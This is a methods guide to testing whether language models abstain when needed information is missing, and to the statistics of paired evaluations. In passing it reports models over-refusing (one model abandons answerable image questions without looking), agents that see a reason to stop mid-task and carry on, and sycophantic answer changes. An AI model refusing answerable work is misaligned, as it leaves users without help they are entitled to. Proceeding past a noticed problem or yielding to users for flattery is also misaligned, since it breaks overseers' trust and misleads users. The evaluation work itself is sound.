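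In longer texts, it can be hard to see which passage is necessary. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver has to translate new ones. The researchers scored every example sentence by the damage its removal would do:

damage = number of questions that need a word found in no other example

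A question needs a word if the word appears in the question or in its official answer. In a puzzle about Pali, only the third example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need it, so deleting that example causes damage of at least 2. In seven of the puzzles, deleting any single example does no damage because the examples repeat one another.

This score can be wrong, since a solver may work out a missing word from related forms. Gemini 3 Flash judged 13 of the 46 damaged puzzles still solvable, and GPT-5.4 judged 23 solvable.

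The researchers removed the example whose loss was most damaging from one copy of each puzzle and a random example from another, and told the models to write "N/A" if information was missing. After the targeted deletion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 11 puzzles that it had answered when they were complete. It also newly abstained on 10 puzzles after the random deletion, so the targeted result is weak evidence that it noticed the gaps. Random deletion is an imperfect control because it sometimes removes a necessary example too. Each version ran only once, so chance probably also played a large part. Claude abstained on 13 of the complete puzzles, but on only four of those again after the targeted deletion.

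Removing too much information makes the test easier. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of unanswerable questions, includes items made by deleting everything before the final question of a mathematics or science problem. A model that notices such a large gap may still overlook one missing number. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) removes the supporting passage along with its whole topic family, then supplies ten other passages. The remaining text is then unlikely to imply the answer, but it may also have little to do with the question. A model could refuse because the topic is wrong, without checking for the needed fact.

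### Four reasons to abstain

A missing fact is only one reason why a direct answer may be wrong.

| Reason | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | The notes give no closing time | Say that the time is missing |
| Unclear intent | The question asks about "the office", but the notes describe two | Ask which one, or give both times |
| False premise | The question asks why the office closes at 4 p.m., but the notes say 6 p.m. | Correct the time |
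| Unknown answer | The question asks when the office will close in 2090 | Explain that nobody knows |

Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish these four, along with questions whose answers are subjective or may be out of date. Models were nearly perfect at abstaining on one dataset of questions with unknown answers, but almost never abstained on MediQ, which contains medical questions with the patient's details removed. A score pooled across question types would therefore depend mostly on the proportion of each type. For example, a model that abstains on 95% of questions with unknown answers and 20% of questions with missing context would score 80% if four-fifths of the questions had unknown answers, but 35% if four-fifths had missing context.

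Each reason also needs its own edit. To make the intent unclear, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) drops one qualifier, such as a year or an episode number, from a clear question and keeps all the other words.

A model can overlook a missing fact when the question supplies a false premise. In one problem from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), Jones has 14 items and the text gives no price. When the question mentioned that Jones was born in Ohio, a model replied that it could not determine the total in dollars. When the question instead began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model answered $42. The paper treats this as a failure to check an invented price, which is debatable because "given that" usually introduces something the reader should assume. A premise that contradicts the text would be a clearer test.

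### Scoring complete and incomplete versions in pairs

*Pair scoring* gives credit for an item only if the model answers the complete version correctly and abstains on the incomplete one. *Dr. No* (2026) reports this as "dual accuracy" for questions about images. A model that always answers or always abstains gets one version of every item wrong, so it scores zero. If the tester averaged the scores on the two versions instead, a model that always abstains would score 50%.

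The two percentages don't determine the pair score. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 complete versions correctly and abstains on 70 of the 100 incomplete ones, so it fails 10 complete versions and 30 incomplete ones.

| Where the failures fall | Items with at least one failure | Pair score |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 are among the same items as the 30 | 30 | 70% |
| The 10 and the 30 are on different items | 40 | 60% |

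The score can fall anywhere between these limits, and would be 63% if the two kinds of failure were independent. Testers therefore have to record the results for each item.

A model can pass up to 25% of pairs by abstaining at random. If it knows every answer but abstains with probability *q* whatever the notes contain, it passes a pair with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* is one half. If it must also answer correctly on the version without the irrelevant fact, the probability falls to *q*(1 − *q*)², which is at most 4/27, or about 15%.

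Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* that a model's abstention rate can be misleading on its own. They gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain, and then replaced the correct answer with another wrong answer. OpenAI's Astra abstained 74.1% of the time when the correct answer was missing, but also 63.0% of the time when it was present. On average, removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points, and the rise was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

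The models had to answer from memory, so this result doesn't show that they are poor at recognising gaps. A model that can't recall the right answer can't detect that it is missing from the list. Removing a fact from supplied notes avoids this problem because the model can check whether the notes contain it.

Zhang and Li used an even stricter score for AI agents that analyse biological data. An agent received credit for a correct answer only if it also reacted when the researchers removed the evidence and followed the evidence when they reversed it. The Claude agents' score fell from 95% under ordinary marking to 41%. Any change of answer counted as a reaction, including a switch to another unsupported answer. When the researchers required the agent to state that the evidence was missing, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

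### Forced choice, an explicit option and free response

Forcing a model to choose between "5 p.m." and "6 p.m." can't measure whether it would abstain, but it can show how the model chooses without the needed information. When Zhang and Li removed the evidence for the correct option, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. They often worked by elimination, because the data still contained evidence against the other options. In 35% of these runs, the agent stated that the question could not be answered from the data, and in 84% of those it gave the benchmark's answer anyway.

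The researchers then added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer". The agents chose it in 57% of runs with the evidence removed and never with the data intact, and the credit fell from 77% to 31%. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 had noticed that a gene was missing but still named the expected cell type, and with the extra option it abstained on the same data. Much of the failure therefore came from the answer format, though the option is also a hint that information may be missing. *Whose Facts Win?* found with its conflicting tables that models don't always use such an option when they have one.

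Stronger hints can make models abstain on questions they could have answered. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) added an example of an unanswerable question to the prompts of 13 models, which led to 272 new abstentions on answerable questions. In 76% of those cases, the model's earlier answer had been reasonably good, with an F1 score of at least 0.5. Such an example should therefore appear in every prompt variant or in none.

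Free response is closest to ordinary use but harder to score. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) sorts replies to problems with a missing premise into five categories, which would look like this in the office example.

| Category | Reply |
|---|---|
| Silent hallucination | It closes at 6 p.m. |
| Explicit assumption | Assuming normal office hours, it closes at 5 p.m. |
| Conditional answer | If it keeps the same hours as the bank, it closes when the bank does. |
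| Abstention | The notice doesn't give a closing time. |
| Asking | Do you have the office's opening hours? |

The paper treats asking for the missing information or giving a conditional answer as better than a plain refusal, which is less useful to the user. The tester should decide in advance whether an answer that states an assumption counts as abstaining, because that choice can change the results considerably.

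Large tests usually leave the sorting to another model. The judge that Kirichenko and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with people's labels 88% of the time. It recognised 83% of real abstentions, and its published precision implies that it also mistook about 9% of direct answers for abstentions. If those rates held everywhere, a model that really abstained 70% of the time would appear to do so in 0.83 × 0.70 + 0.09 × 0.30, or 61%, of cases. The tester can reverse the calculation:

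true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

where *r* is the share of real abstentions that the judge recognises and *f* is the share of direct answers that it mistakes for abstentions.

The correction works only if *r* and *f* are the same for every version, which is doubtful here because the judge's prompt included a label for whether the model *should* have abstained. The prompt also included a warning that the label could be wrong, but the label may still have biased the judge's verdicts on vague replies. A judge for a battery should see only the question and the reply, and people should check a sample of its verdicts from each version.

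### Stated confidence as a second measure

A model may answer both versions but report lower confidence on the incomplete one. To measure the difference, the tester asks for the most likely closing time and the chance, from 0 to 100, that this time is correct. The tester asks for a best guess even if the model abstains, because otherwise a confidence of 90 could refer to the decision to abstain. If average confidence is 90 without the irrelevant fact and 60 without the needed one, leaving out the closing time lowers confidence by 30 points.

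When Zhang and Li removed the evidence in their experiment, average confidence fell from 90 to 69. A confidence of 69 was not excessive as an estimate of being correct, because the Claude agents got 83% of the questions right with no data at all. Asking separately whether the data supported the answer was more informative, since agents still reported full support in only 16% of the runs with the evidence removed. Testers should therefore ask both how likely the answer is to be right and whether the notes support it.

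### Abstention after reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Their most surprising result came from two models trained to write out long reasoning before answering. The table compares each with the model it came from. "Abstention" is the average share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention |
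|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, trained from it | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, trained from it | 80% | 43% |

The paper reports an average fall of 24%, which matches the mean of the two drops, 20 and 28 percentage points. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but did not improve its abstention, and sometimes made it worse. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

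Part of the fall in s1.1's abstention rate may come from the set-up, since the researchers inserted the words "Final Answer" after its reasoning, which could encourage it to answer. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained on 66% of the questions, as often as Llama 3.3, so a low rate is not inevitable for reasoning models. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 abstained on 66%, 64% and 68% of the questions at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, respectively.

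These models are now old, and the best current ones can do far better. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents on questions about land change in satellite images, and every question allows "insufficient evidence" as an answer. That answer is correct for 12 questions, each run three times. The last column shows how often the models gave it for answerable questions that required them to recognise something in the images.

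| Model | Correct abstentions, out of 36 | Abstention on answerable recognition questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 | 40.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 5.0% |

Astra had the best score on the unanswerable questions, a perfect one, but it also gave up on more than a third of the recognition questions, usually after two or three tool calls and without opening an image. It declined 25 of the recognition questions in all three runs, and Opus answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. Astra's perfect score is therefore partly due to its general tendency to give up. The small differences in the middle column mean little because there were only 12 unanswerable questions, but the differences in the last column are too large to dismiss.

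### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often models notice that information is missing and how often they abstain. A judge model checked each model's reasoning for the first and its final answer for the second. The researchers call the difference between the two rates the *detection-to-abstention gap*. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking.

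| Method | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Abstained after noticing | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Prompt to check the information first | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% | 96.1% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% | 93.4% |

The original model detected more than half of the gaps but abstained on only about a fifth of the questions. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and correct abstentions. Judge-Then-Solve, the researchers' own method, trains the model to first write whether the question is answerable, then either solve it or stop. The training also rewards agreement between this verdict and the final response, so the 99.3% mainly shows that the model learned to do what the researchers rewarded.

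A prompt alone produced most of the improvement. Judge-Then-Solve did not help Qwen detect more gaps than the prompt did, and Qwen still missed over a quarter of them. The smaller DeepSeek model's detection rate rose from 56.5% with the prompt to 88.7% with Judge-Then-Solve, but its accuracy on complete questions fell from the original 91.8% to 86.8%.

The same failure occurs when models carry out tasks instead of answering questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives agents pairs of tasks, one that they should carry out and one that they should not. When the reason to stop emerged during the task, Claude Opus 4.7 saw it and carried on in 17.5% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.1% and GPT-5.5 in 28.1%. Gemini never came across the reason in another 13.7% of runs, compared with 1.0% for Opus. Instructions to stop when something is wrong would not help much in those runs, because the agent first has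 to look for the problem.

A model can also abstain for the wrong reason. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) removed one fact from long chains of logical deduction, so that the conclusion no longer followed. GPT-5.5 correctly judged the conclusion unproven in 84 cases, but its reasoning identified the missing fact in only 34 of them. In 21, it attributed the failure to other facts that it could have proved. OpenAI releases only a summary of the model's reasoning, so some of the other explanations may have been correct in the full version. Still, a tester can easily ask the model to name what is missing and give credit only if it does.

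Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tried to train models to stop sooner. They found that reasoning models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then kept going. Their reward, called SURE, discourages the continuation:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*) / *n*

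Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and correctly abstains after 40 sentences in total scores 0.625. If it stops after 12 sentences instead, it scores 0.917.

The researchers trained four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and compared SURE with two simpler rewards.

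| Reward | Average reasoning on unanswerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1,261 tokens | – |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 tokens | −2 points |
| Accuracy with a length penalty | 243 tokens | −9 points |
| SURE | 591 tokens | −3 points |

SURE raised the abstention rate by 17.5 percentage points in the results section, but the average gain in the abstract is 14.7%. It shortened reasoning by 44% across both kinds of question and reduced accuracy much less than the plain length penalty did. But all three rewards improved abstention, including the accuracy-only reward, which shortened reasoning on unanswerable questions by only 7%. Training on unanswerable questions may therefore explain much of the improvement, and shorter reasoning may mainly save time.

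## How many items are needed, and how should the results be tested?

EarthRecord asked each of its 12 unanswerable questions three times, so every model got a score out of 36. The repeats show how consistently a model handles those 12 questions, but another 12 could produce quite different scores. Similarly, a battery with 50 variants of each of 20 items has 1,000 prompts, but the results still depend on how the model treats those 20 sets of facts.

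Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the tester could have used. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the average score on the sample and the average over that larger set. For independent questions, it is

standard error = √(variance of the scores / number of questions)

This formula underestimates the standard error when questions come in related groups. *Clustered standard errors* correct for this by allowing scores within a group to be correlated. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and clustering by passage raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. In a battery, the variants of an item form such a group.

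Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, multiplies the necessary number of questions by

1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups

One comparison between two models on the MMLU-Pro benchmark would need 432 questions if the questions were independent. Accounting for a correlation of 0.036 between questions in the same subject, with about 859 questions in each of 14 subjects, raises this to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. This correction is appropriate only for conclusions about subjects in general, not just those 14.

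The tester therefore has to decide what the conclusion should cover. If it should hold for other wordings of a cue, adding items is not enough. In simulations reported in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), confidence intervals that ignored the choice of prompt wording missed the true value more often as the number of items grew. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) resamples 20 experimental conditions, such as different personas, instead of questionnaire items, to test whether an effect recurs across conditions. Repeated runs of the whole test are rarely a useful sample. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compared conditions using three runs of each, and the runs were so alike that one difference came out at more than 30 standard deviations. The paper warns against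 taking that figure at face value and recommends comparing answers item by item.

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by simulation. For a battery of 200 items, a program draws 200 items at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the contrast. Each drawn item keeps all its variants and answers, because drawing single prompts would break up the matched sets. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, but it is convenient for less standard measures. For example, Huang and Zhang (2026) use it in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* for correlations between model rankings.

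### Comparing answers item by item

Some items are easier than others, and a comparison of two overall averages includes that variation as noise. A paired analysis removes much of it by first calculating the difference between two variants for each item:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is large when the model tends to get the same items right in both variants. Kotawala found that, across 40 comparisons between models, pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15.

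The usual paired test for one yes-or-no result per prompt is *McNemar's test*, which uses only the items whose result changes. In the invented results for 200 office items, changing the header moved 24 answers from "6 p.m." to "5 p.m." and six the other way. If the direction of each of these 30 changes were as random as a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 700 experiments. To show that the header had more effect than a paraphrase, the tester still has to compare the two net changes directly.

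The number of items depends on how many answers change as well as on the net difference. Write *p* for the share of items whose answer differs between the variants and *d* for the net difference. The number of items is

*n* = [1.96√*p* + 0.842√(*p* − *d*²)]² / *d*²

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.842 gives 80% *power*, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of size *d* in 80% of experiments. Suppose 20% of the pairs disagree, 12.5% in one direction and 7.5% in the other, so that the net difference is 5 points. Then

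*n* = [1.96 × 0.4472 + 0.842 × 0.4444]² / 0.0025 ≈ 626

Simpler approximations give almost the same answer. Kotawala's formula gives about 620, and the one in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives 628.

| Pairs that disagree | Items to detect 5 points | Items to detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 312 | 77 |
| 20% | 626 | 155 |
| 30% | 940 | 234 |

Testing a model that often changes its answer for unrelated reasons requires more items. A small pilot can estimate the share of pairs that disagree. With 100 items and 20% of pairs disagreeing, the smallest difference the test can detect with 80% power is about 12.5 percentage points.

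### Why an interaction needs four times as many items

Suppose a tester crosses the official header with last place. Write *a* for the share of "6 p.m." answers with both cues, *b* with the header only, *c* with last place only and *d* with neither. The two effects are

header effect = (*a* + *b*) / 2 − (*c* + *d*) / 2

interaction = *a* − *b* − *c* + *d*

Let σ² be the variance of each cell's average, after removing differences in difficulty between items, and assume that the noise in the four cells is independent. The header effect is half of a sum and difference of the four averages, so its variance is 4σ²/4 = σ². The interaction is not halved, so its variance is 4σ². Its standard error is therefore twice as large, and reducing it to that of the header effect takes four times as many items.

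In the example with 20% disagreement, detecting a 5-point header effect averaged over both positions takes about 314 items, and detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 1,256. An interaction half that size would take about 5,000. Using a divisor of four for both effects, as in Fitch's formulas, makes their standard errors equal but doesn't make the interaction easier to detect, because it shrinks the interaction to a quarter of its size and the header effect only to half.

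Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, report interaction tests beside the main effects. They wrote 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, and crossed three embedding models, which search a legal handbook, with two language models, which write the answers. To analyse the 600 answers, they fitted the regression

result = question + embedder + language model + (embedder × language model) + error

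The question term gives each question its own baseline, so the regression compares systems on the same questions. The standard errors are clustered by question. The table shows the *p*-values, each the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect.

| Effect | Answer is correct | Answer is supported by the retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Embedder | below 0.001 | 0.011 |
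| Language model | 0.499 | 0.021 |
| Interaction | 0.962 | 0.017 |

Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.2 lowered the share of supported answers by 9 and 10 points with two of the embedders, but raised it by 2 points with the third, Kanon 2. The average change, a fall of 5.7 points, is therefore not a good estimate for any of the three. Butler and Butler founded the company that makes Kanon 2, which was also the best embedder, so an independent replication would be useful.

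Their standard errors also allow a rough check of the fourfold rule. Depending on which two embedders are compared, the interaction would need 2.8, 3.6 or 4.7 times as many questions as the language model's main effect to be estimated as precisely. The ratios differ from four because the rule assumes independent noise, whereas here the effects of changing the language model under different embedders are correlated across questions.

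They conclude from the 0.962 that the gains in correctness simply add up. The estimated interactions are only about one point, but 100 questions are few for detecting them. For supported answers, the interactions have standard errors of 5 to 6 points. If the estimates for correctness are similarly precise, the test could easily miss an interaction of 10 points.

For yes-or-no results, many researchers use logistic regression, which works in log-odds. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a logistic regression that treats the items' baselines as a random sample and tests whether the effect of a prompt depends on the type of sentence. Because log-odds and percentage points are different scales, this model may find an interaction that doesn't appear in percentage points.

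### Showing that a cue has no material effect

To claim that a cue doesn't matter, a tester must first choose a margin, the largest effect they would consider negligible. An *equivalence test* then checks whether the data rule out effects beyond that margin in either direction. *M-GATE* (2026) uses the standard rule, which requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within the margin. The table shows this rule applied to invented results with a margin of 5 points.

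| Items | Changes each way | Net effect | 90% interval | Differs from zero? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 and 8 | 4 points | −3.3 to 11.3 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 102 and 98 | 0.4 points | −1.9 to 2.7 | Not shown | Yes |
| 2,000 | 230 and 170 | 3 points | 1.4 to 4.6 | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary test is non-significant in the first two rows, but the first row is compatible with an effect of 11 points. A small battery will often leave both questions open, as Fitch's 13 word pairs did. A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin, as in the third row. *NOLLI* (2026) found such differences between English and Korean puzzles for four models, all well within its margin of 10 points.

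With a margin of 5 points, 20% disagreement and a true effect of zero, an equivalence test needs about 685 items for 80% power. A 2-point margin needs about 4,280. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* used a 2-point margin on 1,037 questions but did not attempt an equivalence test on an exam with only 77 questions.

The margin has to be based on something other than the results. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. *PRISM* (2026) added a 7-point margin after its main results were known, and rightly labels that analysis exploratory.

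Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, distinguish an unresolved result from a confirmed absence of effect. They measured how often models give in when a user disputes their answer, and whether this changes when an instruction about the answer's format moves from the user's objection to the original question. On 196 open-ended questions, moving the instruction changed Qwen3-4B's rate by 0.7 points, which passed an equivalence test with a 4.5-point margin. On a smaller multiple-choice set, the rate changed by 7.8 points, which was not significant, and they called the result unresolved. However, they widened the equivalence margin to 15.2 points for this set because it had fewer items. They should have kept the same margin, because an effect is just as important when a small sample makes it harder to measure.

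Even a convincing null result for the average can hide large effects on single items. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of meaningless words before exam questions. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro did not change, but it fell by 19.7 points on the tenth of the questions with the largest losses. Picking the worst tenth exaggerates the loss, because some questions fall into that group by chance. The 19.7 points therefore exclude the loss expected from chance alone, which the researchers estimated by resampling answers given without the extra words.

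### Fixing the main contrasts in advance

A battery with five cues has five main effects and ten two-way interactions. If none of the 15 effects is real and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 54%. *Holm's method* controls this risk. The tester sorts the *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. For Butler and Butler's three interaction tests (the third is for answers both correct and supported), the smallest *p*-value would have to be below 0.0167, but it is 0.017, which is slightly too large.

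Whether a result is statistically significant can depend on which tests are counted as one family. In Gupta and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment, moving the format instruction had opposite effects on two models, with a *p*-value of 0.0059 for the difference. Under Holm's method, this difference is significant in a family of the six main tests but not in a family of all 41 contrasts. The researchers report both results and prefer the first, arguing that repeat runs and control tests should not make a main claim harder to establish. That is reasonable, but the choice of family is convincing only if the tester makes it before seeing the results.

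Huang and Zhang chose their nine main tests after a first look at the data, and they acknowledge that Holm's method cannot correct for that. They then repeated the main comparison with 80 new items and reworded prompts, and found the same pattern. When a tester notices something unexpected, the best remedy is to test it again on new items.

Correction also increases the number of items needed. In the McNemar example, dividing the 5% significance level equally among 15 contrasts raises the number from 626 to about 1,140, compared with about 835 for three main contrasts. A tester can limit the increase by naming a few main contrasts and reporting the rest as exploratory.

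### Repeated answers and token probabilities

A model's *temperature* setting controls how randomly it chooses words. At a temperature above zero, the same prompt can produce different answers, and averaging several answers per prompt reduces this noise. In Miller's example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, averaging two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half. No number of answers per question can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the differences between questions remain.

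New items are therefore usually more useful than repeats. On the benchmark MMLU, Messing found that asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget first for more questions and then for more prompt wordings. A few repeats still make sense, because someone has to write and check each new item, while a repeat takes only computing. With several answers per prompt, the tester calculates the share of each answer for every item and compares these shares between variants. McNemar's test does not apply to shares, so Gupta and colleagues, who collected 20 answers per prompt, used a paired rank test.

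Setting the temperature to zero is a poor way to avoid the noise. The model then gives its most likely answer, so a model that gives in to a user 20% of the time may appear never to do so. A temperature of zero also doesn't guarantee identical answers. *Phantom Gains* (2026) ran an unchanged model twice at this setting on the same mathematics problems, and 7.5% of the verdicts changed. In a direct test, sending requests one at a time instead of 64 at once cut the changes from 8% to 2%. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* also found that reordering the options changed a closed model's answers about as often as repeating the same order.

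Token probabilities remove sampling noise when the answer is the model's first token. They are unsuitable when the model reasons before it answers, since the probabilities before the reasoning may differ greatly from the final choice. Results also depend on the format of a written answer. Huang and Zhang ranked ten models by how far a user's objection moved them, and asked for the final verdict as free text, as yes or no, or as a lettered choice. The correlations between rankings from different formats were 0.30 to 0.63 when the user merely disputed the answer, and 0.78 to 0.93 when the user stated the opposite opinion. A battery should therefore use one format throughout, preferably the one users will see.

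### Replies without a usable answer

Some replies stop too early or give no recognisable answer. Dropping them can create a difference between variants if one has more of them. Suppose these are the results for two headers:

| Header | "6 p.m." | "5 p.m." | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official notice | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Visitor comment | 50% | 42% | 8% |

Excluding unusable replies, the official header's advantage is 6.9 points. If every unusable reply had been "6 p.m." under the visitor header and "5 p.m." under the official one, the advantage would be 2 points. With those answers swapped, it would be 12. Huang and Zhang calculated such bounds wherever the rate of invalid replies differed by more than 2 points, and their main effects for fixed answer formats kept the same direction. An abstention is a valid reply and should have its own category.

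Gupta and colleagues counted truncated replies as not giving in. The length limit cut off 21% of Qwen3-4B's replies in one condition and 38% in the other, and this difference could have looked like an effect of the instruction's position. They checked this item by item, and adjusting for truncation changed the estimated difference between two models only from −6.1 to −6.3 points.

### Keeping only the items the model first got right

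Many researchers first ask a question without the cue, keep the items that the model answers correctly, and then count how many of those answers the cue changes. This overstates the effect, because some of the first answers were lucky. Suppose a model answers 50 items correctly 90% of the time and another 50 correctly half the time. The tester asks all 100 questions twice, with no cue either time. On average, the model answers 70 questions correctly the first time and gets 17 of those wrong the second time.

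| First answer | Items | Changed the second time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 17 | 24% |
| Wrong | 30 | 17 | 57% |

Accuracy is 70% both times. But if a tester kept only the 70 items answered correctly the first time and added a useless cue the second time, the cue would seem to flip 24% of the right answers. The same thing happens in real models. When Huang and Zhang replayed an answer that a model gave only in a minority of runs, an objection usually moved the model back to its majority answer, almost regardless of the objection's content.

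The remedy is to use one set of answers to select the items, then collect new answers to those items both with and without the cue. In the example, 24% of the answers in each new set would be wrong, so the measured effect would be zero.

This makes the comparison fair, but it still covers only items that the model tends to know. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models followed a misleading suggestion more often on questions they had first answered incorrectly, and an analysis limited to correct first answers excludes those questions. Such an analysis can also have too few items. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), one condition had only 12 usable examples for Gemma-2-9B.

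The selection also gives each model a different set of items, which can change a result. Moving the format instruction raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B gave in to the suggested answer by 14.3 points on the 42 questions it had answered correctly (*p* = 0.085), and by 19.0 points on the 36 that another model had also answered correctly (*p* = 0.046). Shared items make a comparison between models fairer, but one model may still be much more confident in its answers than the other. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) therefore measures the difference in log-probability between the model's own answer and the suggested one before the suggestion is made. Comparing items with similar differences helps to separate a stronger response to the cue from a weaker original preference.

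A tester can avoid the selection by analysing every item and reporting changes both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separately counts right answers that a model abandons without new evidence and wrong answers that it corrects when given evidence. A model that never changes its answer would abandon no right answers but would also fail to correct any wrong ones.

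## What happens when all the cues compete in one battery?

Most of the experiments so far changed one or two cues at a time, so they reveal little about what a model does when several cues support different answers. Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, gave six models pairs of product reviews and recorded which review each model cited first. They tested 18 features in 252,000 trials, with the reviews in each pair differing in only one feature. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a review dated 2026 beat an undated one at odds of about 2 to 1, and an undated review beat one dated 2019 at about 2.3 to 1. If each date had a fixed effect on the log-odds, the 2026 review would beat the 2019 review at about 4.6 to 1. The estimated odds were over 10,000 to 1. Odds that high mean only that the model nearly always cited the newer review first, but that is still far more often than the other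 two results predict.

No pair set a recent date against another feature, so the experiment can't show whether a model would still choose the newer review if that review were off topic. To test this, a tester has to cross the cues.

### Identifying a cue and following it

Zhang and colleagues crossed several cues in *What Counts as Evidence?*, using 500 invented scenarios and 13 models. In one scenario, a reference binder is in either the upper or the lower cabinet. A trusted record gives its location at 10:00, and later messages relay observers' reports. The model must then choose which location the evidence better supports for 14:00. The prompt may also list eight earlier cases for each observer, showing which reports were correct.

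Each scenario produces 48 separate requests, and a model never sees its answers to the others.

| Part | Requests | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 28 | Whether the model can state the facts, such as which observer has the better record |
| Crossed cues | 8 | The effects of the observers' records, the quality of the evidence and its independence |
| Exchanged records | 2 | Whether the choice changes when two disagreeing observers exchange records |
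| Order, time and repetition | 8 | The effects of text order, event time, and repeated or independent reports |
| Verified answer | 2 | Whether the model is right when a trusted record settles the question |

The separate identification questions are the most useful part of the design. If a model ignores an observer's record, the tester can use these questions to check whether the model failed to work out which record was better. The table shows results from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. Effects are in percentage points, and a negative effect of text order means the model favours the later text.

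| Model | Identifies the better record | Exchanged records | Event time | Text order | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 99.8 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 87.0 | 1.0 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 68.2 | −13.8 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 | 8.7 |

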